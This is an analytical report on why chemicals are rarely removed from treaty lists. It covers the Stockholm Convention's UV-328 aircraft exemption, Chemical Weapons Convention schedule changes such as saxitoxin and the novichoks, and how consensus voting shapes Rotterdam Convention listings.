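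In September 2022 the committee recommended a ban. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022* (2022) records that it also identified some uses that would need to continue. The conference listed UV-328 in Annex A in May 2023, with exemptions for products such as certain vehicle parts, industrial coatings, photographic paper and blood collection tubes, but not for aircraft. The aviation industry had assured the committee that it was already changing to alternatives for the sealing tapes and adhesives in which it used UV-328.

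That assurance was wrong, because after the listing UV-328 turned up in those products, in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, so together they held roughly 35 kilograms. But the ban covers imports as well as use, so a country that imported one of these planes after the ban took effect could have broken the treaty.

Ethiopia asked for a new exemption on 25 October 2024, according to a report on a trade website, ChemRadar's *Ethiopia Proposes Amendment to Annex A of Stockholm Convention* (2025). That was six months and three days before the conference opened, just in time for the notice period in Article 21. But the ban would take effect on 26 February 2025, two months before the conference. The United Nations' *Ethiopia* (2025), the depositary's notice, records that Ethiopia opted out of the entire listing on 25 February, the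 last day available. Several other parties also opted out.

If the other governments refused the exemption, the states that had opted out would have no duty under the convention to control UV-328 in any product, including the plastics and coatings that account for far more of it than aircraft do. With a narrow exemption, those states could withdraw their opt-outs, which the convention allows at any time, and accept the rest of the ban.

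### The argument over reopening the entry

The European Union supported Ethiopia on condition that the exemption be as short as possible and last no more than five years. It reasoned that civilian and military aviation might need time to find alternatives and use up spare parts.

IPEN, a network of environmental groups that campaigns against toxic pollutants, and ACAT, an Alaskan organisation, opposed any reopening in a joint submission. They argued that the proposal was unprecedented and would convey "that no listing can ever be seen as final". They also argued that it would leave companies that had invested in safer substitutes worse off than those that had waited, give other companies less reason to develop substitutes, and take up time that the secretariat and the committee could otherwise use for new chemicals. They said the exemption was unnecessary because alternatives had been on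 the market when the parties listed UV-328 and the aerospace industry had taken part in the review from the start.

As evidence, they noted that no company had applied to keep using UV-328 after the EU added it in 2020 to a list of substances that require authorisation. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The EU itself thought that aircraft might still need the chemical, possibly because EU authorisation covers the use of a substance within Europe but not finished products imported from elsewhere.

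Krishnamurthy (2025) interviewed Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, during the conference for *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*. Carlini feared that the parties would begin to reopen other old listings. She did not blame Ethiopia for the request, and suspected that airlines' economic interests were behind it.

The concern about incentives is the strongest part of this case. The committee depends on companies to tell it where they use a chemical. If a company can stay silent during the review and get an exemption later, it has less reason to search its supply chain in time. Some delegates in the working group shared this worry and thought late requests might also give companies an unfair advantage over competitors.

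However, the industry's mistake would have largely harmed countries that did not make it. Ethiopia had no control over what a trade association told the committee in Geneva or Rome. Even a careful review would also probably miss some uses of an additive that amounts to a few grams in an aircraft.

Finality also creates a problem at the time of listing, because governments that believe an entry can never be loosened have a reason to request every exemption they might want before it closes. This happened a good deal at the 2025 conference, which listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos and a family of chemicals called medium-chain chlorinated paraffins. Governments obtained many exemptions that the committee had not recommended, some of which may last until 2041. The EU was among them, with requests for defence and aerospace uses. Dubrova and Allan report IPEN's complaint that governments had added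 exemptions "just in case".

IPEN's two objections conflict, because refusing late exemptions makes early ones more valuable. It might be better to start with a narrow list of exemptions and have a demanding procedure for adding one later, which the convention lacks. The committee would review each request, and the applicant would have to explain why it missed the first deadline.

The claim that reopening an entry was unprecedented is also true only for loosening. The parties had already reopened the entry for PFOS in 2019 to withdraw several permitted uses, and that did not cause a comparable dispute about finality, although companies that had relied on the permitted uses could have objected that no exemption was final. In practice the parties treat an entry as open to tightening but closed to loosening, even though the amendment rule is the same for both.

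### The May 2025 amendment

On 9 May 2025, the last day of the conference, the parties adopted two linked decisions. The first, the legal amendment set out in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), permits UV-328 in water-sealing tape for aircraft insulation and decking, and in adhesives and coatings for a range of aircraft systems. The exemption covers use but not production, and it expires by the end of 2030.

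In the second decision, the conference "strongly urges" parties not to use the Article 22 procedure again to add exemptions once it and the committee have considered a chemical. It also asks states that use the aircraft exemption to report each year on quantities, applications and progress towards ending the use, and asks the committee to assess that information for the next conference.

Delegates drew different lessons from the outcome. Colombia's representative called the situation absolutely extraordinary and welcomed the request not to repeat it. Chile's representative thought that flexibility and a willingness to adapt define international environmental law, and that the convention should remain pragmatic.

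The warning has limited legal force because it urges rather than forbids. It also left the text of Article 22 unchanged, so a future conference could accept another late exemption by the same vote. The warning covers only new exemptions and permitted purposes, so read literally, it does not discourage a proposal to delist a chemical completely, which would loosen control far more. The parties probably did not think about delisting, since nobody had proposed it. A government that did propose it could point out that the warning does not apply, but it would face the same fears about precedent, and they would be stronger.

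The review committee had no part in the change. When its members met in autumn 2025, John Mumbo of Kenya asked whether they would discuss the aircraft exemption. The chair, Peter Dawson, said the conference had given them no mandate to consider it and had already amended the annex. A delisting could go through in the same way, without any scientific assessment. Skipping the assessment makes removal formally quicker than listing, but it also gives cautious governments a defensible reason to vote against removal.

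The correction was slow even though nearly everyone had accepted it. The depositary notified the parties of the amendment on 9 October 2025, so it took effect only on 9 October 2026, almost two years after Ethiopia's proposal and more than 19 months after the ban. During those 19 months, a state that had neither opted out nor obtained the exemption had to choose between refusing affected aircraft and risking a breach. A state that must ratify each amendment can use the exemption only after ratifying this one.

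Governments adjusted their own rules during 2026. The South African Government told industry in February that companies could apply to use the UV-328 exemption, and the UK Government's *Summary of responses and government response* covers a revision of national law on several chemicals, including UV-328. The review committee met again in September. Its agenda, in the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, included two proposals to list more flame retardants, one from Norway and one from the EU, and several reviews of exemptions, but no removals. The parties can next change the annexes at the 2027 conference.

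### Has any listed chemical stopped meeting the criteria?

No chemical is known to have been taken off the lists. This is less surprising than it would be for a list of species, because most of the criteria describe properties of a molecule. Under Annex D, a chemical generally counts as persistent if half of it takes more than two months to break down in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. A common test for build-up in living tissue is whether the concentration in fish or other aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water.

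A listed chemical could still fail the tests for listing in two ways. Better measurements might show that the committee had overestimated its persistence or toxicity, in which case the listing would have been a mistake from the start. Or so little of the chemical might remain that the committee could no longer conclude that its spread was likely to do enough harm to warrant global action.

The second possibility is harder to judge. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), in a daily report from the conference, notes that monitoring shows concentrations of many listed pollutants falling or holding steady worldwide. This is weak evidence for removing any of them, because production could resume if the controls ended. That risk might be small for a chemical with many substitutes and no remaining stocks, but delisting it would also bring little benefit, since hardly anyone would want to use it.

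If the parties wanted to test whether their list contains errors, it would be sensible to start with the chemicals whose science was most disputed, because mistakes are most likely there. One is UV-328, because of the doubts about how it travels. Another is the pesticide endosulfan, which the committee could advance only by majority vote at all three stages of its review. A third is Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant that the committee held back for a year while members debated the evidence of harm. None of these disputes shows that a listing was wrong. Ethiopia did not dispute that UV-328 met the criteria, and asked only for permission to use it in aircraft.

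They have no routine for doing so, which limits what the absence of known failures can prove. The absence of removals doesn't prove much about the procedure either, because a delisting procedure that worked perfectly could easily have produced none. Suppose one listing in fifty was a mistake and the parties promptly corrected every mistake. A list of 37 chemicals would still have a 47 percent chance of containing no mistakes, and therefore of showing no removals. If one in twenty was a mistake, the chance would be 15 percent.

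The convention's three-stage review makes it plausible that few of the 25 chemicals added since 2001 were listed by mistake. The review is much stricter than the process governments used to fill the first CITES appendices. The first twelve chemicals were listed before the review committee existed, but they include DDT, dioxins and PCBs, whose persistence and toxicity are well established.

If the list controls something it should not, that is more likely to be part of an entry than a whole entry. Recent entries cover large families of related chemicals, whose members can differ. The committee has been reviewing one such family, the dioxins and furans that contain bromine. Andreas Buser of Switzerland, who drafted its risk profile, told the committee in 2025 that members with four to eight halogen atoms clearly met the persistence criterion, that those with two or three probably did, and that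 those with a single bromine atom probably did not. China's expert, Xuezhi Xiao, doubted that the evidence supported conclusions about the whole group. The committee postponed its decision and put a revised profile on its September 2026 agenda. If the parties list the whole family, the single-bromine members could be controlled without qualifying on their own, and removing them later would require an amendment under Article 22.

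## Why has no chemical been removed or downgraded under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

No chemical has been removed or downgraded under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because hardly anyone has asked for it. The procedure for changing the treaty's lists is the same whether a change tightens or loosens controls, but the only downgrade its scientific advisers are known to have debated is that of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, and no state seems to have formally proposed it. Most of the other listed chemicals are as dangerous as they were when the treaty opened for signature in 1993. Removing a chemical would also change less than one might expect, because the treaty bans all chemical weapons, including those made from unlisted chemicals.

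### A ban that does not depend on the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a general ban, whereas under the Stockholm Convention governments have few duties concerning a chemical until the parties list it. The OPCW's official text defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, protection against poisons or domestic law enforcement, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general-purpose criterion. For example, a drum of pesticide on a farm is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it.

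The three schedules in the treaty's annex on chemicals serve the narrower purpose of identifying the chemicals for which governments must make declarations and accept inspections. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

Suppose the parties removed a nerve agent from Schedule 1, the strictest of the three schedules. A government would no longer have to declare a small laboratory that made the agent for research, or count the agent towards the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that each state may hold. But using it to kill someone, or storing it for that purpose, would still be illegal. Until 2020, no schedule covered the novichoks, a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, but *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) points out that the treaty already prohibited their use as weapons.

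Some oversight would also remain if a chemical were removed from the schedules. The convention has a lighter system of declarations and inspections for plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. A large plant built to make the delisted agent could still count as a weapons factory if the agent had almost no peaceful use.

Removing a chemical could, however, make one use of it legal. The treaty defines a riot control agent as a chemical "not listed in a Schedule" that causes irritation or disabling effects which soon pass. Police may use these agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. If the parties delisted an irritant, police might therefore be able to adopt it. A delisted nerve agent would still not meet the definition, because its effects do not soon pass.

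### What separates the three schedules

The annex sets out criteria for each schedule. Governments must take these criteria into account when they consider a chemical, but the chemical need not meet all of them.

| Schedule | Examples | Risk to the treaty | Peaceful use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve agents, mustard agents, ricin, saxitoxin | High | Little or none | Limited to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, with a cap of one tonne per state |
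| 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Significant | Not made in large commercial quantities | Plants declare amounts above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and face inspection above ten times that amount |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Some | May be made in large commercial quantities | Declaration and inspection of plants that produce them |

Each schedule also covers ingredients for making the toxic chemicals.

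The Convention has criteria for adding a chemical to a schedule but none for removing one. A history as a chemical weapon is a Schedule 1 criterion that can never lapse, but it does not by itself tie a chemical to the strictest schedule, because nearly the same criterion appears under Schedule 3. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, for example, are in Schedule 3 because industry needs them in bulk.

The main difference between the schedules is therefore how much peaceful use a chemical has, and this can change. If doctors found an important use for a Schedule 1 chemical, it might fit better in Schedule 2. If industry stopped using a chemical, that would be a reason to move it to a stricter schedule, because it would be harder to explain why anyone still made it. On many other control lists, falling use suggests that a control has become unnecessary. The criteria can support a downgrade, but they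 offer few grounds for complete removal unless the original judgement of a chemical's toxicity was wrong.

### One procedure for every change

Article XV of the convention sets out how the parties change the schedules:

1. **Proposal.** Any state may propose a change. It sends the text and supporting information to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and passes them on to all parties.
2. **Evaluation.** Within 60 days the Director-General assesses the possible consequences for the treaty and its operation.
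3. **Recommendation.** Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. The council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile of the organisation.
4. **Objection period.** The recommendation becomes final if no state objects within 90 days of receiving it.
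5. **Conference.** If a state does object, the conference of the parties decides at its next session.

Including the usual 180-day wait after approval, an unopposed change could go from proposal to entry into force in about a year.

These steps are the same for additions and removals, and the article refers only to "changes". The treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, whose experts advise the Director-General, confirmed in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2008) that the parties can add chemicals, delete them or move them between schedules.

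The objection rule also treats additions and removals alike. A single state can object to the council's recommendation to add a chemical or to reject a proposed removal, but the objection only sends the matter to the conference. A removal would also get the same evaluation as an addition, unlike a delisting under the Stockholm Convention.

The parties could also add criteria for removal fairly easily, because the existing criteria are in the same annex as the schedules and Article XV applies the short procedure to the whole annex.

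### The official record of changes

The title page of the OPCW's text records every change to the treaty since it entered into force in 1997. Apart from corrections of errors, there are three:

- In 1999 the parties relaxed the notice that governments must give before transferring small amounts of saxitoxin for medical use.
- In 2005 they made it possible for states that joined late to convert former weapons factories to peaceful use, although the general deadline for conversion had passed.
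- In 2020 a set of additions to Schedule 1 took effect.

The claim that no chemical has been removed or downgraded is therefore correct. The numbering of entries in Schedules 1 and 2 is minor further evidence, because it has no gaps and the new entries continue the original sequence.

Although the parties have never removed or downgraded a chemical, two of the three changes eased a rule and only one extended control. Neither easing changed the schedules, so someone who compared only the 1997 lists with today's would find four additions and miss both easings. Three changes are too few to establish a tendency in either direction, but they show that the same simplified procedure can ease rules as well as extend control.

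### Saxitoxin

Certain marine algae and freshwater bacteria produce saxitoxin, and people who eat contaminated shellfish can become paralysed and die. The United States studied it as a weapon during the Cold War. Laboratories also need it for kits that test for this kind of poisoning and for research on nerves.

Saxitoxin's place in Schedule 1 was in doubt from the beginning. OPCW's *Report of the Seventeenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) recounts that the United States proposed listing it in 1984. The draft treaty put it in Schedule 1, with a footnote noting that some negotiators preferred Schedule 2. The negotiators settled on Schedule 1 in 1992, in the last stage of the talks.

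Soon after the treaty entered into force, its rule on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals caused a practical problem for saxitoxin. Both governments involved in a transfer must notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. The rule makes sense for nerve agents, but a test kit contains only 5 micrograms of saxitoxin, and a month's delay during an outbreak of shellfish poisoning could lead to deaths. In 1998 the OPCW held a seminar on legitimate needs for the toxin to help the Executive Council settle the matter. Thirty-seven government experts and scientists from 22 member states attended.

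The council approved a solution in January 1999, and it took effect on 31 October that year. For medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less, governments now need to notify the OPCW only by the time of the transfer. That amount would supply a thousand test kits. People have died after swallowing less, so the parties accepted a small risk to avoid a more likely harm.

Saxitoxin stayed in Schedule 1 and kept its other controls. A country that receives some may not pass it on to a third country, and both the sender and the recipient must still report the transfer each year. In the terms used for other treaties, the change was closer to an exemption than to a downgrade.

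Some of the treaty's advisers thought it should go further and move saxitoxin from Schedule 1 to Schedule 2. The Scientific Advisory Board's 2008 report recorded the arguments that the move would greatly reduce paperwork and that the toxin had considerable peaceful use in very small quantities, which fits poorly with the Schedule 1 criterion of "little or no use". The board did not recommend the move but agreed to discuss it at a later session. The Director-General told the member states that he looked forward to any advice it might give.

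The board had saxitoxin on its agenda again in 2009, according to the OPCW's report of that session, and adopted a fact sheet on the toxin in 2011. By then the question had changed to whether Schedule 1 covered the form of saxitoxin that the United States had turned into a weapon. The toxin exists in several chemical forms, and the identification number in Schedule 1 belongs to a different one, so the entry might have missed the substance the negotiators wanted to control. The board concluded that Schedule 1 does cover the weapon form. Although the earlier discussion had included a possible downgrade, the fact sheet makes no recommendation about Schedule 2.

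This is the closest the convention is known to have come to downgrading a chemical. It does not count as a failed proposal, because the board can only advise and no state seems to have proposed the change under Article XV.

There are two plausible reasons why nobody did. The 1999 change had already removed the most harmful effect of the listing, so a downgrade would mostly have reduced paperwork. It would also have loosened control more than it appears to. A plant normally has to declare a toxic Schedule 2 chemical only if it handles more than 100 kilograms a year. Even the special 1-kilogram threshold for BZ is 200 million times the amount in a test kit. Probably no laboratory would have reached either threshold, so little control would have remained beyond national totals and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty. A government that wanted some record of who was shipping a deadly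 toxin had good reason to prefer the narrower 1999 change.

A compromise would have been to move saxitoxin to Schedule 2 and give it its own, much lower threshold, like the one the annex already sets for BZ.

### Relief by interpretation

Governments have also limited what the schedules cover without changing their wording. Ricin, another Schedule 1 toxin, comes from the castor plant, whose oil is an ordinary industrial product. Under a strict reading, castor oil mills could have been subject to the reporting rules for chemical warfare agents. In 2000 the conference decided that the rules did not apply to the mills.

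The member states took a similarly narrow view of salts, which are chemically altered versions of a compound that are often easier to store or handle. The Scientific Advisory Board recommended treating the salts of scheduled chemicals like the chemicals themselves, because the two usually differ little in toxicity. The states disagreed with the board on regulatory grounds, so the schedules generally do not cover a salt unless they mention it. The general ban still applies to any salt used as a weapon.

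In its 2008 report, the board advised against adding a large number of newly discovered toxic compounds to the schedules, because each would bring more reporting and inspection. It preferred to rely on the general ban, and the Director-General agreed. This advice is evidence that experts do not always favour more control. The general ban made the advice easier to give, since using an unscheduled compound as a weapon would still be prohibited.

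These decisions also reduce the pressure to remove chemicals from the schedules. Castor oil producers would probably have campaigned against the listing of ricin if they had been subject to inspections meant for weapons laboratories. Once the conference had exempted them from those inspections, they had no reason to care which schedule ricin was in.

### Salisbury and the four new entries

The schedules did not change for more than twenty years. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Schedule 1 was therefore incomplete from the start, and some of the governments that approved it knew this.

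On 4 March 2018 someone used a novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Sturgess sprayed some on her wrists and died nine days later. The United Kingdom accused Russia of the attack, which Russia denied.

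*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study by a former OPCW official, describes the diplomacy that followed. In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules. Russia suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change, apparently without realising that only a member state can start the process. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed listing two large families of novichoks.

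Russia answered on 30 November with a rival package of five elements. Two covered a smaller part of the same two families, and the third was one more novichok. The fourth was a group of carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth was a group of chemicals that some publications had described as novichoks.

The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. In February the council voted to reject the Russian package. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that the OPCW's staff had found that four of the package's five parts met the guidelines but that the fifth might not, and that Russia refused to withdraw it.

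On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal and Burundi objected to the recommended rejection of Russia's, so the matter went to the conference. Russia offered to merge the two texts, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the fifth element of its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, a daily report from the meeting, notes that the same session could not agree on the organisation's budget.

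The additions took effect on 7 June 2020. Without the objections, the joint proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier.

The fifth element shows that the criteria can keep a chemical off the list even when a powerful state wants it there. The criteria's role in the listing of the carbamates is less clear. The carbamates had never been made into weapons, so the case for listing them presumably rested on their toxicity. The OPCW's staff thought they qualified, but listing them may also have been part of a compromise between Russia and the Western states to reach consensus. If so, they would be difficult to remove even if new research showed that they were less dangerous than expected, because proposing their removal could reopen the compromise.

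### Have the listed chemicals lost their relevance?

The simplest explanation for why no chemical has been removed is that almost everything in the schedules still belongs there. This is convincing for Schedule 1, because nerve agents stay toxic and destroying every declared stockpile does not remove the knowledge of how to make them. OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) argues that, as the destruction of those stockpiles nears its end, the organisation must shift to preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging. On this view, a listing can matter even when no state admits to holding the chemical.

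Recent events also suggest that Schedule 1 is too short. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled several of the new entries but fell outside all of them. Costanzi and Koblentz had already recommended listing further novichoks and carbamates. The 2023 report warns that artificial intelligence may make it easier and faster to design toxic chemicals that no schedule covers.

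The newest entries would be hard to challenge in any case, because little is publicly known about them. In 2023, the board found that basic information was missing on their physical properties, toxicity, breakdown and medical treatment. It asked governments to share what they knew, and OPCW (2024) records that it again requested a workshop on the subject. Costanzi and Koblentz mention computer models that do not support the very high toxicity a former Soviet chemist reported for the novichoks. This discrepancy is hardly a reason to delist agents that have killed someone, but it shows that the data are uncertain, as they were for many early CITES listings.

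The explanation is weaker for Schedule 2. One of its criteria is that industry does not make the chemical in large commercial quantities, and industry has changed a lot since negotiators chose the original entries in 1992. The board's 2008 report describes production spreading to countries such as Brazil, China and India, and single plants supplying much of the world's demand for a chemical. Some of the 14 entries in Schedule 2 might now fit better in Schedule 3.

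It is difficult to know why no chemical has been removed or downgraded without going through the listed chemicals one by one. The 2008 report covered six topics concerning the schedules, including saxitoxin, ricin and salts, but did not test each entry against its criteria. Kelle notes that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board commented in April 2018 on reviewing and possibly amending the schedules, for reasons unrelated to the Salisbury poisoning, but the change that followed concerned only nerve agents. More recently the board has concentrated on detection and treatment. OPCW (2025), for example, repeats a recommendation to collect information on diagnosing and treating people poisoned by toxins.

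There may also be little demand for removals. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial market, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare its work or accept inspections. The users most clearly harmed by a listing were those who needed saxitoxin test kits, and they got relief within three years of the treaty's entry into force. Companies that handle Schedule 2 chemicals have more to gain from a downgrade, because they must declare smaller quantities and report in more detail than they would under Schedule 3. If any entry in the schedules is out of date, it is most likely in Schedule 2.

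## Do consensus and supermajority rules cause the imbalance?

Voting rules do not cause the imbalance on their own. A rule that makes it hard to remove an item from a list usually makes it just as hard to add one, so a high threshold slows both growth and shrinkage. But it can turn a small difference in governments' willingness into a large difference in results, and it can keep a decision in place after most governments have stopped supporting it. The Rotterdam Convention lists chemicals by consensus, and its visible problem is that a few governments keep chemicals off the list. In the International Whaling Commission, the same three-quarters rule first kept whaling legal and later kept it banned.

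### The argument from the single objector

Most listings have no expiry date, so they continue until the parties end them. If the parties decide by consensus, any one of them can stop a removal by objecting. The usual argument is that in a treaty with nearly 200 members, some government will probably always have a reason to object, so a listed item will stay on the list for ever. The government might object, perhaps, because it distrusts a neighbour's inspectors or wants a concession on something else.

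This is right about items that are already listed, but it leaves out how they got there. Under the same rule, any one party can also block a new listing, so a company that sells a dangerous chemical needs only one friendly government to keep it off the list. By itself, then, consensus keeps a list at its current length.

A supermajority rule has the same effect, but weaker. Suppose a treaty requires three quarters of the votes for any change. An item can be added only if at least 75 percent of voters support controlling it, and removed only if that support falls to 25 percent or less. Between those figures, the item keeps its current status. This range almost disappears under a simple majority and covers everything short of unanimity under consensus.

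A high threshold therefore preserves whichever decision came first. If 60 percent of governments want to control each of two equally dangerous chemicals, one can be listed and the other unlisted simply because support for controlling the listed one was once higher.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a treaty has 190 member states, and each state independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting to any proposal. Consensus requires that none of them objects, which has a probability of 0.99^190, or about 15 percent. This probability is the same for additions and removals, so if governments proposed 100 of each, about 15 of each would pass.

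Now suppose states are slightly more reluctant to remove items than to add them, so that each has a 0.5 percent chance of objecting to an addition and a 2 percent chance of objecting to a removal. The table shows the chance of consensus for this treaty and for a smaller one.

| Chance that each state objects | Consensus among 50 states | Consensus among 190 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (additions) | 78% | 39% |
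| 1% (no difference) | 61% | 15% |
| 2% (removals) | 36% | 2% |

With 190 members, additions succeed about 18 times as often as removals, although removals attract only about three more objectors on average. With 50 members, additions succeed about twice as often. Consensus therefore magnifies the difference between members' willingness to add items and their willingness to remove them, especially in larger treaties, but something other than consensus must cause that difference.

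A three-quarters rule would eliminate this difference. On average, fewer than four of the 190 states would vote against a removal, so almost every addition and removal would pass. A supermajority rule magnifies differences in support only when support is close to the threshold. If each state had a 78 percent chance of voting for an addition and a 72 percent chance of voting for a removal, about 84 percent of additions and 18 percent of removals would reach three quarters. Under a simple majority, almost all of both would pass.

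The least realistic assumption is that states object independently. Governments object in groups, and the same ones object to the same item at one conference after another. If the outcome of each conference were independent of the last, a proposal with a 39 percent chance of passing at each one would have a more than 99 percent chance of passing within ten. Some proposals have failed at more than ten conferences because the objector's interest has not changed.

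### The Rotterdam Convention's rules

The Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties. Once they list a chemical in Annex III, each government states whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions, and exporting governments must make their companies comply. The listing does not ban the chemical. A government that refuses imports must also stop its own industry from making the chemical for the home market, so that it cannot use the treaty to shield domestic producers.

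The *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (Secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, 2020) requires consensus for every change to Annex III, its list of chemicals, whether the change adds or removes a chemical. Each change then binds all parties. Three quarters of the parties voting can amend the treaty's other annexes, and a party can opt out of those amendments. The drafters gave the list of chemicals the strictest rule, probably because no government could opt out of a listing.

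To start a removal under Article 9, a party must send the secretariat information that was not available at the time of the listing. The review committee checks this information against the same criteria it uses for listings.

A removal is easier to start than a listing because it takes only one government. A listing normally needs at least two governments, from different regions of the world, to have banned or severely restricted the chemical. But Article 9 requires new information for a removal, so it offers no obvious way to correct a listing that the parties misjudged on the evidence they already had.

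The treaty also produces candidates for listing without anyone having to campaign for them. A government that bans a chemical must report the ban within 90 days, and the chemical goes to the committee after two suitable reports. The same article does not require governments to report that a ban has ended. This difference affects how many proposals reach the conference, and it would remain under any voting rule.

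### Eight blocked listings

The Rotterdam Convention adds chemicals to its list by consensus and has trouble doing so, which suggests that consensus is not what makes lists grow. Its 2025 conference considered ten candidates and listed two. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records that the parties put off the other eight until their next meeting, in 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) names the six governments that objected to chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in wide use.

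| Chemical | Main use | Governments that opposed listing in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acetochlor | Weedkiller | Several, unnamed |
| Chlorpyrifos | Insecticide | Russia |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Building materials | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| Iprodione | Fungicide | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran |
| Mercury | Industrial | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia |
| Methyl bromide | Fumigant | Iran, Russia, with a reservation from India |
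| Paraquat | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Venezuela |
| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Weedkiller | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela |

Where the objectors are known, they never numbered more than six, which is less than 4 percent of the parties. A three-quarters vote would probably have listed most of these chemicals. This is hard to confirm, because under consensus a government that dislikes a listing can stay silent once another has objected. Methyl bromide is the most doubtful case, since many parties opposed it when the discussion opened.

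The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the pesticide chlorpyrifos, which the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions both considered in the same building during the same two weeks, with many of the same governments present. The Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it. A few days later, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it in trade. The Stockholm parties can vote if consensus fails, which gives an objector a reason to bargain before it is outvoted. But the treaties differ in more than their voting rules. Stockholm also offers exemptions and an opt-out, which made the listing easier to accept, and Rotterdam offers neither.

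Sources disagree about which countries are blocking the listings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the remaining eight cases almost entirely to countries that produce the chemicals. For the pesticides, the Council of the European Union points to countries whose farmers use them and which fear higher costs and shortages. Brazil and others complain that private certification schemes treat a listing as a ban and shut their farmers out of markets. Observers at the conference replied that major schemes had already classed the blocked pesticides as hazardous. The EU considers all these arguments irrelevant to the treaty's criteria, which do not cover prices or the availability of alternatives. That is correct, but a government with a veto can object on other grounds.

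### Ten years for fenthion and carbosulfan

The two pesticides that the conference listed in 2025 show that a veto can last a long time but can end. Countries that used the pesticides had blocked both. According to RightOnCanada's *African countries launch action to end sabotage of UN Convention*, a post on a campaign site, Sudan alone had blocked fenthion, and India alone had blocked another insecticide, trichlorfon. The conference listed trichlorfon in 2017.

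Fenthion and carbosulfan took longer. SPREP, the Pacific islands' intergovernmental environment organisation, records that the parties deferred both in 2017 and failed to agree on either in 2019. They failed again in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 every party supported the listings, and Latin American governments and the EU said they were concerned about what they called a ten-year delay. The length of the delay depends on when the count starts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin says fenthion was found to meet the criteria in 2015, while the listing decision in Rotterdam Convention (2025) cites a decision from the 2017 meeting. The carbosulfan listing took effect on 22 October 2025, according to the depositary's notice from the United Nations (2025).

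The listing of chrysotile has been delayed far longer. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, but 19 years later six of them still opposed listing it.

A Rotterdam veto usually delays a listing, because a blocked chemical normally goes onto the agenda of the next conference. A proposal with only a 15 percent chance each time would have a 55 percent chance of passing within five independent attempts. In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the countries that objected to listing chrysotile, proposed that the conference drop any item it had not completed after three ordinary meetings, but then withdrew the proposal. If that rule had applied from the start, the conference would probably have dropped fenthion and carbosulfan before the opposition to them ended.

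The queue may soon grow, because the review committee has recommended listing methyl parathion, another insecticide. The BRS Conventions, the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm treaties, expected the chemical to reach the 2027 conference if the committee completed the accompanying guidance document in 2026. The committee met from 15 to 18 September that year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026).

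### Has anyone used Article 9?

Governments seem never to have used Article 9 to remove a chemical. The secretariat's archive of listings on the Rotterdam Convention website shows one removal, in 2015, of concentrated liquid formulations of the insecticide methamidophos. But the decision (Rotterdam Convention, 2015) widened control by listing methamidophos in every form, and it deleted the narrower entry because that entry had become redundant.

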